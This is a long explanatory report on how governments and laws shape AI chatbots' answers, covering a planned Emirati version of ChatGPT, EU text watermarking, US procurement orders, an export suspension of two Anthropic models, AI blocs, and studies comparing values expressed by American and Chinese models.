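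The two texts are not consecutive versions of one document. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a revision in December, and a post that summarises rules may drop a qualification for brevity. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) restated the commitment as a promise never to use system messages (the standing instructions that OpenAI places above a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The promise does not mention post-training, which is how Semafor expected the Emirati version to be made.

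The October text limits what a local law can achieve. Any change must not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and compliance must be consistent with the red lines. Complying with a law that forbade all mention of an opposition movement would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. But OpenAI judges each conflict itself, and it could lose the market if it refuses to comply.

### Would the monarchy's line break the rules?

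If the government version answered a question about people imprisoned for criticising the state with only the government's account, the consumer promises would not apply, because a government bought the product. Objectivity is a default in the Model Spec, which a customer can override with an explicit instruction. According to OpenAI's March post, requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent.

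That reasoning works if the government writes an instruction telling the assistant to present official positions. Ministries' websites do the same, and nobody expects them to be neutral. It works badly if OpenAI trains the position into the model, because there would be no instruction to inspect and OpenAI itself would have moved the model away from its published default. The rules don't clearly forbid this, but it defeats their stated reason for allowing customers to change a model's point of view.

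The notice requirement also has a gap. It applies when legal requirements change an answer, so it doesn't obviously cover a government's mere preference that its chatbot not discuss a subject. A state that put its preferences in a contract instead of a law might not trigger the notices.

The red line on manipulation is the strongest ground for an objection. A chatbot that gave a whole population one side of every political question would look a lot like manipulation. However, the Model Spec's more detailed rule forbids content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, and allows political content for a broad audience. The Emirates could argue that a political message addressed to everyone is allowed. But one of the rule's examples of a forbidden request is about turning Indian voters against their government, so a whole national electorate can count as a target. A version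 built to make Emiratis favour their rulers seems close to that example.

The prohibition on eroding civic participation offers less protection in a country that has little of it. Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reports that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, describes the Emirates as a state that punishes dissent and has no independent media.

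An internal tool that states the government's position and identifies it as such would therefore probably comply. A version for the public or for schools that was trained to hold the same position without disclosing it would probably breach the red line on manipulation, though OpenAI could defend a narrower reading. The distinction matters because OpenAI's plans once extended beyond officials. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme for partner governments, it offered customized ChatGPT to citizens and presented the programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI. The Emirates became the first partner, in a deal that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes as rooted in democratic values.

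### India and Turkey: pressure without a regional version

Governments have also objected to answers from chatbots that had no local edition. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that he had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said the answer broke Indian law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

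On 1 March the ministry told platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. After start-ups and investors protested, the ministry replaced the advisory two weeks later with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still asked for labels on unreliable output.

Google also stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections in India shortly before the country's general election. Google had announced similar limits for the United States in December 2023, before the dispute, and applied them in other countries too, so this was probably not a concession to the minister. Refusing to discuss elections anywhere is simpler than getting each country's politics right, and it helps a company avoid accusations of taking sides, but it makes the answers less useful for everyone.

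Turkey's dispute was over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI that replies publicly to users of the social network X. In July 2025 it posted vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. An Ankara court blocked access to about 50 of the posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and prosecutors opened an investigation. That same week xAI was removing antisemitic posts the chatbot had written for users elsewhere, so later changes in Grok's behaviour may not have resulted from the court's order.

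The court could use an ordinary blocking order because Grok's answers were public posts with their own addresses. Answers in a private chat can't be blocked individually in this way. A government that dislikes a chatbot's private answers must block the whole service, persuade the developer to change it, or get its own version. As more political conversation moves into private chats, requests like the Emirates' should become more attractive to governments that can afford them.

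Some governments may not need to ask for a regional version to get a chatbot that avoids criticising their leaders. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study that found major models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. If so, the global product already has some of the restrictions a regional version would add, and comparing the two would understate how much a government's restrictions have shaped both.

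### The race to the bottom in invented numbers

A small model shows when competition would push developers towards giving governments whatever they ask for. All the numbers in it are invented.

Two equally good developers, A and B, want a government contract worth 10 to the winner. Each offers a concession level, k, and the government picks the developer that offers the higher k. At k = 0 the government gets the standard product, and higher levels give it more political control over the answers. Each unit of concession reduces the winner's payoff by 1, through engineering work, bad press, staff who object and customers who leave. The winner keeps 10 − k, and the loser gets nothing.

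If A offers 2, it stands to keep 8. B can offer 3 and keep 7, which is better than losing. A then offers 4, and so on. At 9 the winner still keeps 1, so the bidding continues towards 10, where nothing is left to gain. The government receives nearly all the control it could have asked for and the winner makes almost no profit, an outcome neither developer wanted. Harm to the chatbot's users doesn't affect the bids, which would be the same even if a concession of 9 did 50 units of harm.

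Suppose both developers keep a shared floor that forbids any k above 4. Both offer 4, and the government chooses between them on other grounds. The winner keeps 6. With an even chance of winning, each developer can expect 3 on average, compared with almost nothing in the open race. Companies could therefore want a floor for purely commercial reasons.

Each developer is also tempted to cheat. One that secretly offers 4.1 is certain to win and keeps 5.9, which is 2.9 more than it could expect by keeping its word. The floor lasts only if a developer that breaks it loses about 3 or more through fines, damage to its reputation or lost partners. Secrecy makes the floor harder to enforce, because rivals can't see a clause in a government contract as easily as a censored search page.

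An equal rival outside the pact breaks it even if no member cheats. Developer C offers 4.1, wins, and keeps 5.9, while A and B get nothing. The concession has barely risen, but A and B could now earn more by leaving the pact, and once one of them leaves, the bidding rises towards 10 again. The browser makers avoided this in Kazakhstan because every major browser refused the state's certificate.

The result changes if A's model is clearly better. Suppose the government values A's extra quality as much as 6 units of concession. B can't go above 10 without losing money. A matches B's best offer at k = 4, because 6 + 4 = 10, so it wins with slightly more than 4 and keeps nearly 6. In general, A has to concede about 10 minus the value of its lead. A lead worth 2 means conceding 8, and a lead worth 10 or more means conceding nothing. A's lead limits its concessions as the floor would, without an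 agreement with anyone, but only until rivals catch up.

B can also be an open-weight model that a government retrains to follow any political line it likes, which amounts to a permanent rival bid of 10. How much a better developer must concede then depends on how much better its model is than the best one the government can download. Commenting on *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* on his blog, Issandr Amrani (2026) found it odd that the Emirates wasn't relying on its own models, even if they were less advanced. The most likely explanation is that the government valued the difference in quality. If that is right, OpenAI had room to refuse much of what the government wanted.

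Money outside the contract complicates this. Albergotti reports that MGX, an Emirati technology investor backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. According to Al-Monitor, the November agreements came while OpenAI was seeking Middle Eastern investors for a very large funding round. Suppose the relationship brings OpenAI another 20 in investment. Competition with B would still force it to concede only about 4, because B's limit hasn't changed. But OpenAI would now be willing to concede up to 30, and a government that knew this could bargain for much more than 4. Investors also lose if concessions damage OpenAI's reputation, so they have some reason to oppose large ones.

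No public evidence shows that another developer competed for the Emirati version or that OpenAI lowered its standards to win it, so the model describes a risk rather than a documented event. It also assumes that the buyer wants control over answers, whereas the November projects suggest that the government wants, at least in part, to process permits faster.

The Model Spec argues that competition works the other way. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it assumes that those who restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market. This is plausible when users choose their own chatbot. But when a ministry chooses one for its staff, or for every school in the country, the people facing the restrictions are not the customers, and their dissatisfaction does the supplier much less harm.

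### What can be said for regional versions

The best defence of localization starts from the fact that a single global model isn't neutral. Its defaults come mostly from English text and the choices of a few American companies. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, complains in its editorial *It's time to teach AI that humanity does not speak with one voice* (2026) that English and Western cultural assumptions filter much of the information through which people understand the world. Khaleej Times' *AI debate increasingly focusing on trust, accuracy and cultural relevance* (2026) reports that Arabic remains a weak point in many global systems. That article also presents a new Arabic-focused product, so its claim isn't impartial. But a person who writes in Gulf Arabic and gets stilted answers, or advice based on American inheritance law, has a real complaint.

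A developer can address this complaint by improving a chatbot's dialect and its knowledge of the country and its laws, without changing what it says about the government. Governments may prefer to ask for both kinds of change together, because "culture" is easier to defend than "censorship". It is also unclear whose culture a national version would reflect. Roughly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them from South Asia, and a chatbot tuned to the ruling family's outlook would not reflect the culture of most of them.

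One reasonable test is whether users can switch the regional adaptation off. A resident who can choose Emirati dialect or return to the global default has gained an option. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* points out that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, because generated text ends up everywhere. That is a reason to let people choose, and it applies to the American default as well.

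Defenders can also point to OpenAI's notices, which have the same advantages as Twitter's and should be more informative, since OpenAI has promised to state the type of content removed and the reason.

Notices telling users that an answer has been censored suit omissions much better than slant. A separate filter that deletes a passage can also add the notice. But when post-training has taught a model to describe a policy favourably, nothing has been deleted, and the model has no reliable way to report how its emphasis has changed. Notices may also frighten people in countries that punish dissent, because a message that a question touches on illegal material could make users wonder who else has seen their question.

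Companies find it most useful to reply that refusing would hand the market to a worse supplier. Google used a version of this argument to justify google.cn in 2006. In the Emirates, that supplier would be Chinese. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told Computer Weekly that growing American involvement would dent the adoption of Chinese technology there, though he expected the Chinese systems already used for public surveillance to stay for some time.

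With the invented numbers, this reply is sound if OpenAI concedes 4 and thereby keeps out a rival that would have conceded 10, because users are better off. But the same reasoning would justify conceding 9. It doesn't tell a company where to stop unless the company has set a limit beforehand, so the red lines matter more than the promise to be better than the competition.

It also assumes that a better model that repeats some of a government's line does less harm than a worse one that repeats more of it, which isn't obvious. People may distrust a clumsy state chatbot and discount its political answers, but if a fluent assistant is usually right about medicine and tax, they could also trust the few answers that a government has shaped.

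## American and European rules that reach users in other countries

The Emirates had to ask OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT that suited its government, but the rules of a larger market can change the product that people in other countries use. If a company must follow a strict rule in a market too valuable to leave, it may apply the rule to all its customers, because running one product is simpler than running two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012, after the city where the EU makes most of its rules.

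The Blaze's *It's getting harder to prove you're human* (2026), an American opinion piece that objects to the effect, traces the idea to an older "California effect", in which California's car emissions rules influenced products far outside the state. European privacy rules similarly helped put cookie banners in front of people far from Europe.

If AI values spread this way, the forecast of nationally divided values would be wrong, because everyone would end up with the values required by the strictest large market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* fairly describes the incompatible AI rules that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing, but companies can respond to different rules with one product.

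### When a company splits its product

Bradford argues that the effect needs a large market, a regulator able and willing to enforce strict rules, and a target that cannot move elsewhere, such as consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to treat that market separately. This last condition varies most between AI rules.

Suppose, for illustration, that a separate European version would cost a company €10 million a year to build, test and maintain, and that the company has 200 million users outside Europe. If applying the European rule to those users costs 1 cent per user a year in complaints and cancelled subscriptions, the total is €2 million, so the company will apply the rule everywhere. At 10 cents per user, the total is €20 million, so the company will make a separate European version.

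Developers are unlikely to apply one country's political rules worldwide. Giving a chatbot separate instructions for that country costs very little, and people in Canada would strongly object if their chatbot took the Emirati monarchy's view of its critics. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules that users hardly notice and weakest for rules about content on which countries disagree. Separate versions are more expensive when a developer retrains a model to satisfy one government, because it then has to maintain a second model to keep the changes from affecting everyone else.

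### The EU duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems released earlier. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026), providers, the companies that build the systems, have this duty, while deployers, the organisations that use the systems to publish things, have separate duties to disclose the output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M*, 2026).

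Nearly 200 companies signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Complex's *Claude Could Put an Invisible AI Watermark on Writing You Wrote Yourself* lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among them, but not xAI. The legal duty also applies to companies that didn't sign.

Marking a picture is fairly easy, because a company can attach a signed note to the file. Text has nowhere to attach one, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine it. The result looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether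 the words match the choices it would produce.

The method is more reliable on longer texts. If a text has ten places where two words were equally likely, a marked text would match the key at all ten, while an unmarked text would do so by luck about once in 1,024 times. With only three such places, an unmarked text would match one time in eight, which is far too often for the test to be useful. In practice, the odds are uneven and texts may be edited, so the results are probabilities.

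The watermark cannot act where only one word is right, such as the answer to a sum, so code and factual passages carry less of it. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content or readability of Claude's answers. DeepMind had tested the technique on some of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and found no significant change in users' ratings of the responses.

A European rule has changed how Claude picks words for people in Brazil and Japan, but it shouldn't change what Claude tells them about immigration or Taiwan. The case is good evidence that a rule can spread through a company's product, but it provides little evidence about whether a regulator's values can spread that way.

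### Anthropic marks text everywhere, OpenAI in the EU

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company will mark the output of supported models wherever it offers Claude. Anthropic explained in August that it did so everywhere because it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", though it would keep looking at other approaches.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka found this puzzling because the watermark operates while the model is writing and needs no retraining, so Anthropic could apparently switch it on for EU users alone. One person replied that the law also covers output used in the EU, and a provider can't know where a text will end up. Someone in Boston, for example, may be writing copy for a German website. On that reading, a provider can be sure of complying only if it marks all output.

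OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 5 October that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would mark text in the EU with its own watermark, textGrain. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that developers who use OpenAI's models through the API can opt to turn the watermark on. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers*, users in the United States and Britain won't be affected.

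Anthropic may have struggled to tell users apart, but OpenAI has shown that a company can do so, at least roughly, for its own chatbot. OpenAI's solution still has the gap that Raschka's correspondent described. When a person in London posts a ChatGPT answer on a French website, French readers get unmarked AI text. It is unclear whether regulators will accept that.

Anthropic kept its global policy after OpenAI's announcement. In November it extended the watermark to older models. Users cannot switch it off, even in countries that never required it, according to Qubit's Hungarian report *Az Anthropic a régebbi modelljeire is kiterjeszti a digitális vízjel funkciót* (2026). Developers can avoid the mark on four of the older models by changing the default sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of words, according to New University's *New AI watermarks blur the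 line on who wrote what* (2026).

The companies also seem to weigh the drawbacks for users differently. IBTimes UK reported in August that OpenAI had held off on marking text partly because it feared false positives and a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. By OpenAI's own figures, replacing 10 percent of a passage's words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17 percent. The detector also wrongly flags about 1 percent of unmarked passages.

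Some of Claude's American users objected in August. Peter Harrell, a lawyer, thought it ridiculous that his own writing could carry an AI mark because Claude had copy-edited it. The political scientist Maya Sen, who dictates and has AI tidy the transcript, said the change would make Claude much less useful to her. Anthropic's reply to the general worry was that the mark covers only words Claude chooses, so a light proofread may leave too little of it to detect. This answers Harrell's objection better than Sen's, because tidying a transcript can involve rewriting much of it.

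The two competitors therefore responded differently to the same law in the same market. The size of the European market made both of them comply, but it didn't determine whether users elsewhere would get the mark. If many users left Claude for an unmarked ChatGPT, Anthropic would have a strong reason to find a durable way to separate regions, and the Brussels effect would end in this case.

### The Digital Services Act and a chatbot's answers

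Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to regulating what a chatbot says. It sets duties for online services that carry other people's content or help users find it. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature, which looks things up on the web before answering, had about 120 million.

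A designated service must assess each year how its design could spread illegal content or harm such things as elections, public health and fundamental rights. It must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The act relies on European and national law to define what is illegal, contains no list of forbidden opinions, and leaves the company to work out how to reduce other risks. That makes it very different from China's Article 4, but it can still affect answers. A company worried about election risks might have its chatbot send European users to official voting information or decline to predict results.

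The law concerns risks in the EU, so a company can comply there and leave the service unchanged elsewhere. A search filter or an instruction is easy to limit to Europe, as Google did with removed links. Reducing the risk through post-training would probably change the model's answers for all users, so the developer's choice of method would affect a user in Kenya more than the text of the law would.

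### The American order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. A model should be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, which means the developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see that they are there.

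The neutrality principle is somewhat lopsided. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and its complaints are about models that, for instance, changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A supplier trying to avoid trouble would learn much more from it about one kind of bias than about the opposite kind.

The order has a narrow legal reach. It works through contracts and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Agencies have to include the principles in their contract terms, and a supplier that breaks them and fails to fix the problem may have to pay for removing its system. Suppliers can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their standing instructions, specifications or test results. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems.

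In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House's budget office told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested, and to give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. None of this obliges a company to retrain the model it sells to the public. The company could give the government a version with separate instructions, much as OpenAI planned to do for the Emirates.

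A company might still change its general model, because maintaining one model is easier than maintaining several and because it wants to stay on good terms with the government. The evidence that this has happened is thin. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Anthropic published its own test of even-handedness a month later. Both came after the order, which is consistent with its having influenced them.

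But the companies had started before the order. Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness in early 2024. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 included a rule against steering users towards an agenda, and that April Meta said that language models leaned left and that it wanted to correct this. The companies could have been responding to users, to criticism of earlier products, or to the change of government in January 2025. A convincing test of the order's effect would compare the same model before and after it, and check whether its answers changed on the subjects the order names but not on others. Nobody seems to have published one.

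Federal purchasing has also met resistance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the dispute was still in court in June 2026, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI's Newest GPT 5.6 Model Is Off Limits For Non-US Users*. The dispute is about how a customer may use a model, so it doesn't test the 2025 order, but it shows that a large buyer doesn't automatically get the terms it wants.

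In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break the law if they censored Americans to satisfy a foreign government. He named the Digital Services Act as one source of such pressure, and worried that companies would apply foreign rules to Americans to make compliance easier. His warning is a legal threat against the Brussels effect, since it would push companies to offer different versions of their products in different countries. It doesn't obviously cover what Anthropic did a year later, because a watermark isn't censorship.

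In December 2025 Trump extended the argument to the American states. He ordered the FTC to explain when a state law that makes a company alter an AI model's truthful output conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. His order gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of a rule that might force models to give false answers. Unlike the purchasing rule, this theory could reach models sold to everyone. Applying it would require someone to decide which outputs were truthful before the state intervened, which is fairly simple for a date but very hard for a question about discrimination.

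### Eighteen days without two models

The American government can also affect foreign users by cutting off their access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. The reported concern was that such models can find software weaknesses that hackers could exploit. AI Central dates the order to 12 June, and García-Herrero and Dutta date it to 13 June, possibly because of time zones.

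The order restricted access by nationality, which is harder for a company to establish than location, and Anthropic had ninety minutes to find a way to do it. Under the order, an American in Berlin could keep using Fable 5 and an Indian engineer in Seattle could not. An IP address gives a fair idea of which country a user is in, but not of their nationality. In 2000, when the Paris court's experts considered asking Yahoo's visitors to declare their nationality, Vinton Cerf objected that people could lie.

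The company said it could not safely follow the directive, so it shut the two models down for everyone. The restriction lasted roughly eighteen days. Americans also lost access under a rule aimed at foreigners because the company could not separate the two groups of users. A European rule put a watermark in American text for much the same reason.

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners in the United States, at the government's request. OpenAI had time to plan this restriction, whereas Anthropic had to take away something people were already using. OpenAI objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. By late October, customers in the Emirates could use one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna.

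AI Central links the episode to American firms' growing use of Chinese models, but some of that growth may have had other causes. The low point in its comparison comes from before February, four months ahead of the order, so part of the rise may have happened before Anthropic withdrew anything. Lindy, the start-up that switched to DeepSeek during the ban, also expected to save millions of dollars, which would have been a reason to switch even without the ban.

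The ban probably made companies test alternatives sooner. A firm that has lost its supplier for eighteen days will want a model nobody can withdraw, and an open-weight model meets that need whichever country it comes from. On 22 July, 179 American start-ups asked the White House to preserve their access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia's chief executive shared an open letter defending open-weight development that Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity had also signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted tighter restrictions because he thought Chinese models could help an adversary's military or assist biological and cyber attacks. In AI Central's account, the argument was about cost and security, with little attention to the content of the models' answers.

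### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Both governments have also been gathering other countries into groups. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven signatories. It covers the critical minerals, energy, semiconductors and advanced manufacturing that AI depends on. Ten more members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a summit in Washington in late June 2026, and the group had 24 members by August. A separate American statement on expanding AI infrastructure had 35 signatories by then.

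China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July, with 29 founding members including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. WAICO deals with AI governance standards, help for countries that want to build their skills, and regulatory coordination.

In August, AI Central wrote that a country could still join both Pax Silica and the Chinese initiative without formal contradiction, because they cover different things. Only Kazakhstan had done so. Its minister for AI went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the signing of the Chinese initiative. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity, and it has attracted record Chinese investment and a data centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia.

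By October the State Department's position had hardened. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* quotes its statement that a country can't be trusted inside Pax Silica if it is also "substantively engaging" in projects with "a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. The statement doesn't name WAICO but almost certainly refers to it, and the word "substantively" leaves room to tolerate a Pax Silica member that does little more than sign on to WAICO. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said that everyone was hedging and nobody wanted a binary choice.

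Other governments are combining American and Chinese technology, which would be awkward if they had to choose a bloc. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain built a platform on a Chinese open model and has a deal with Nvidia for chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, expects Japan, a close American ally, to accept cheaper Chinese models for low-risk work. García-Herrero predicted this pattern, in which governments can restrict hardware but not software. It also means that a country's bloc is a poor guide to which models its people use.

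As these accounts describe them, neither group sets rules about what a model may say. Pax Silica has no evident reason to, since its members can supply chips or nickel without agreeing on how a chatbot should describe Tiananmen. They already disagree about content rules. The EU joined in June, weeks before its marking duty took effect, while the American government was attacking the Digital Services Act as a threat to free speech.

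WAICO is the more likely place for such rules to appear, because it works on standards and regulation. Its members could agree, for example, that each state may decide which political answers are lawful on its territory, which would extend the idea of internet sovereignty that China set out in 2010. Such an agreement would protect national differences without requiring any particular values. China could also promote its own safety tests as a model for others. It has given grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary. The projects vary widely, and a loan for a system that uses AI doesn't commit the borrower to Chinese rules on speech.

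## Tests of whether models from different countries hold different values

Models made in China refuse or deflect questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models do. But most of the value questions people ask chatbots are about other things, such as whether to leave an unhappy marriage, or whether to take a job abroad when their parents are getting old. If AI were dividing by nation as broadly as the forecast suggests, Chinese and American models would tend to give different advice on these questions too. Researchers have tested this in several ways and reached conflicting results, partly because their tests measure different things.

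### Questionnaires, debate statements and dilemmas

The simplest test is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. Many researchers use one by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described each country's culture with six scores, mostly between 0 and 100. The scores cover power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (a preference for achievement and distinct gender roles), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Researchers have a model answer the 24 questions in the 2013 version many times, turn the average answers into the six scores, and look for the country whose published scores are closest.

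Small changes in the answers can change these scores a lot. The formula for power distance is 35 × (Q7 − Q2) + 25 × (Q20 − Q23) + a constant, where Q7 is the average answer to question 7, and so on. If a model's average answer to question 7 rises from 2 to 3, its power distance rises by 35 points. Researchers add the constant to centre the scores on 50. The constant cancels out when they compare two groups that took the same questionnaire, but not when they compare a model with a country's published scores, so it can affect which country a model seems closest to.

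In another test, researchers ask a model whether it agrees with statements taken from real debates. These statements are closer to what people type into a chatbot, but someone has to decide which value each one expresses. Other researchers describe a personal dilemma, ask the model for advice, and grade its answer. This method is the closest to ordinary use, but the grader is usually another language model, which may have the same bias the researchers are testing for.

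The wording of the questions can affect the results of all these tests. The language can too, because a model may answer differently in Hindi than in English, and researchers often rely on machine translations that no native speaker has checked. Many tests also force a choice between fixed answers, which may show little about what the model would do in a real situation.

Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured that last weakness with 924 participants from four Asian cultures (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). The participants filled in value questionnaires, and most also ranked the values that should guide an answer to concrete questions they had picked as important in their culture. The researchers used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a given situation, and were right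 about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, participants ranked conformity above self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but far below it on personal life choices.

People can also give the same answer because of different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean's reason was accuracy and the Chinese participant's was public order. If questionnaire answers predict so little about how a person will weigh values in a real case, there is little reason to expect them to predict more about a model.

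Researchers also need to separate a model's knowledge of a culture from the values the model expresses. A model may describe arranged marriage in India accurately and still advise every Indian user to follow their feelings. Asking a model to answer as a Japanese person would mostly tests its knowledge of Japan. Researchers can observe the values that ordinary users encounter by testing the model without telling it which culture to adopt.

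### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models. Five were American: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Two came from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. Each model answered every question 50 times at maximum randomness, with no country mentioned. For each model, they then added up the gaps between its six scores and those of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States.

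Five of the eight models were closest to the United States. The closest was a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with a total gap of 52 points over the six scores, compared with 87 for GPT-5. The two DeepSeek models were far from China, with an average gap of more than 40 points per score. Two American models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, were closest to Iran.

Llama's match with Iran seems implausible, which is a reason for caution about the other results. Luther and Brown compared the models with only six countries, so a model rated closest to the United States may be just as close to the Netherlands or Australia, which they did not include. Unlike answers from 50 people, 50 answers from one model show how much that model's output varies by chance. They make the average more precise but do not make the questionnaire a better measure. Luther and Brown also changed each question slightly to get all the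 models to respond, and dropped Google's Gemini because it often gave unrelated answers.

Two months later, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, concluded that models do reflect the values of the countries that developed them. They selected 281 statements from debate topics on Kialo, an online debating site, that related to at least one of Hofstede's six dimensions. Agreeing that governments should push for 100 percent renewable energy, for example, counted as strong long-term orientation. They asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in English and Chinese whether they agreed with each statement, and took the most frequent of five answers.

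The main comparison set the two American models, prompted in English, against the two Chinese models, prompted in Chinese. On all six dimensions, the pairs differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do. For instance, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, because such internships treat people unequally. The Chinese models tended to disagree, and described internships as a privilege that people with power can grant.

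But this comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs had responded differently. Two people who agree on 90 of 100 questions will look like opposites on a chart of the other ten. The comparison does show the direction of the disagreements, but it exaggerates their size.

Negru and colleagues also reported each model's average over all the relevant statements, and these averages give a different impression. The table shows them on a scale from −2 to +2, with each model prompted in its home language. The last column shows the gap between the American pair's average and the Chinese pair's.

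| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen 2.5 (China) | Gap between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
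| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.14 |

On all six dimensions, the two American models differ from each other by more than the two countries' averages do. The two Chinese models also do so on five of the six. On power distance, GPT-4.1 is close to Qwen and Llama is close to DeepSeek. A national divide would produce the opposite pattern. Two models per country are too few to show whether such a divide exists, but these results don't support the paper's conclusion.

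Another problem with the test is that the four models being tested also decided which value each statement expressed. Four human reviewers confirmed about 95 percent of a sample of the relevance judgments, but they came from the United States and Europe. No Chinese speaker checked the translations, which were made with Google Translate.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Negru and colleagues found that Qwen matched surveys of Chinese people on all six dimensions, while DeepSeek-R1 departed from them by scoring low on power distance and masculinity and high on indulgence. Luther and Brown also found DeepSeek's values far from China's, but they did not test Qwen. Much of the Chinese pattern in the group comparison probably comes from Qwen.

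The studies also made different comparisons. Suppose that on some scale Americans score 40 and Chinese people 80, while an American model scores 35 and a Chinese model 50. The Chinese model differs from the American one in the expected direction, so a study that compares the two models will correctly report that each reflects its home country. But the Chinese model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people, so a study that looks for the country nearest each model will also correctly report that both are closest to the United States.

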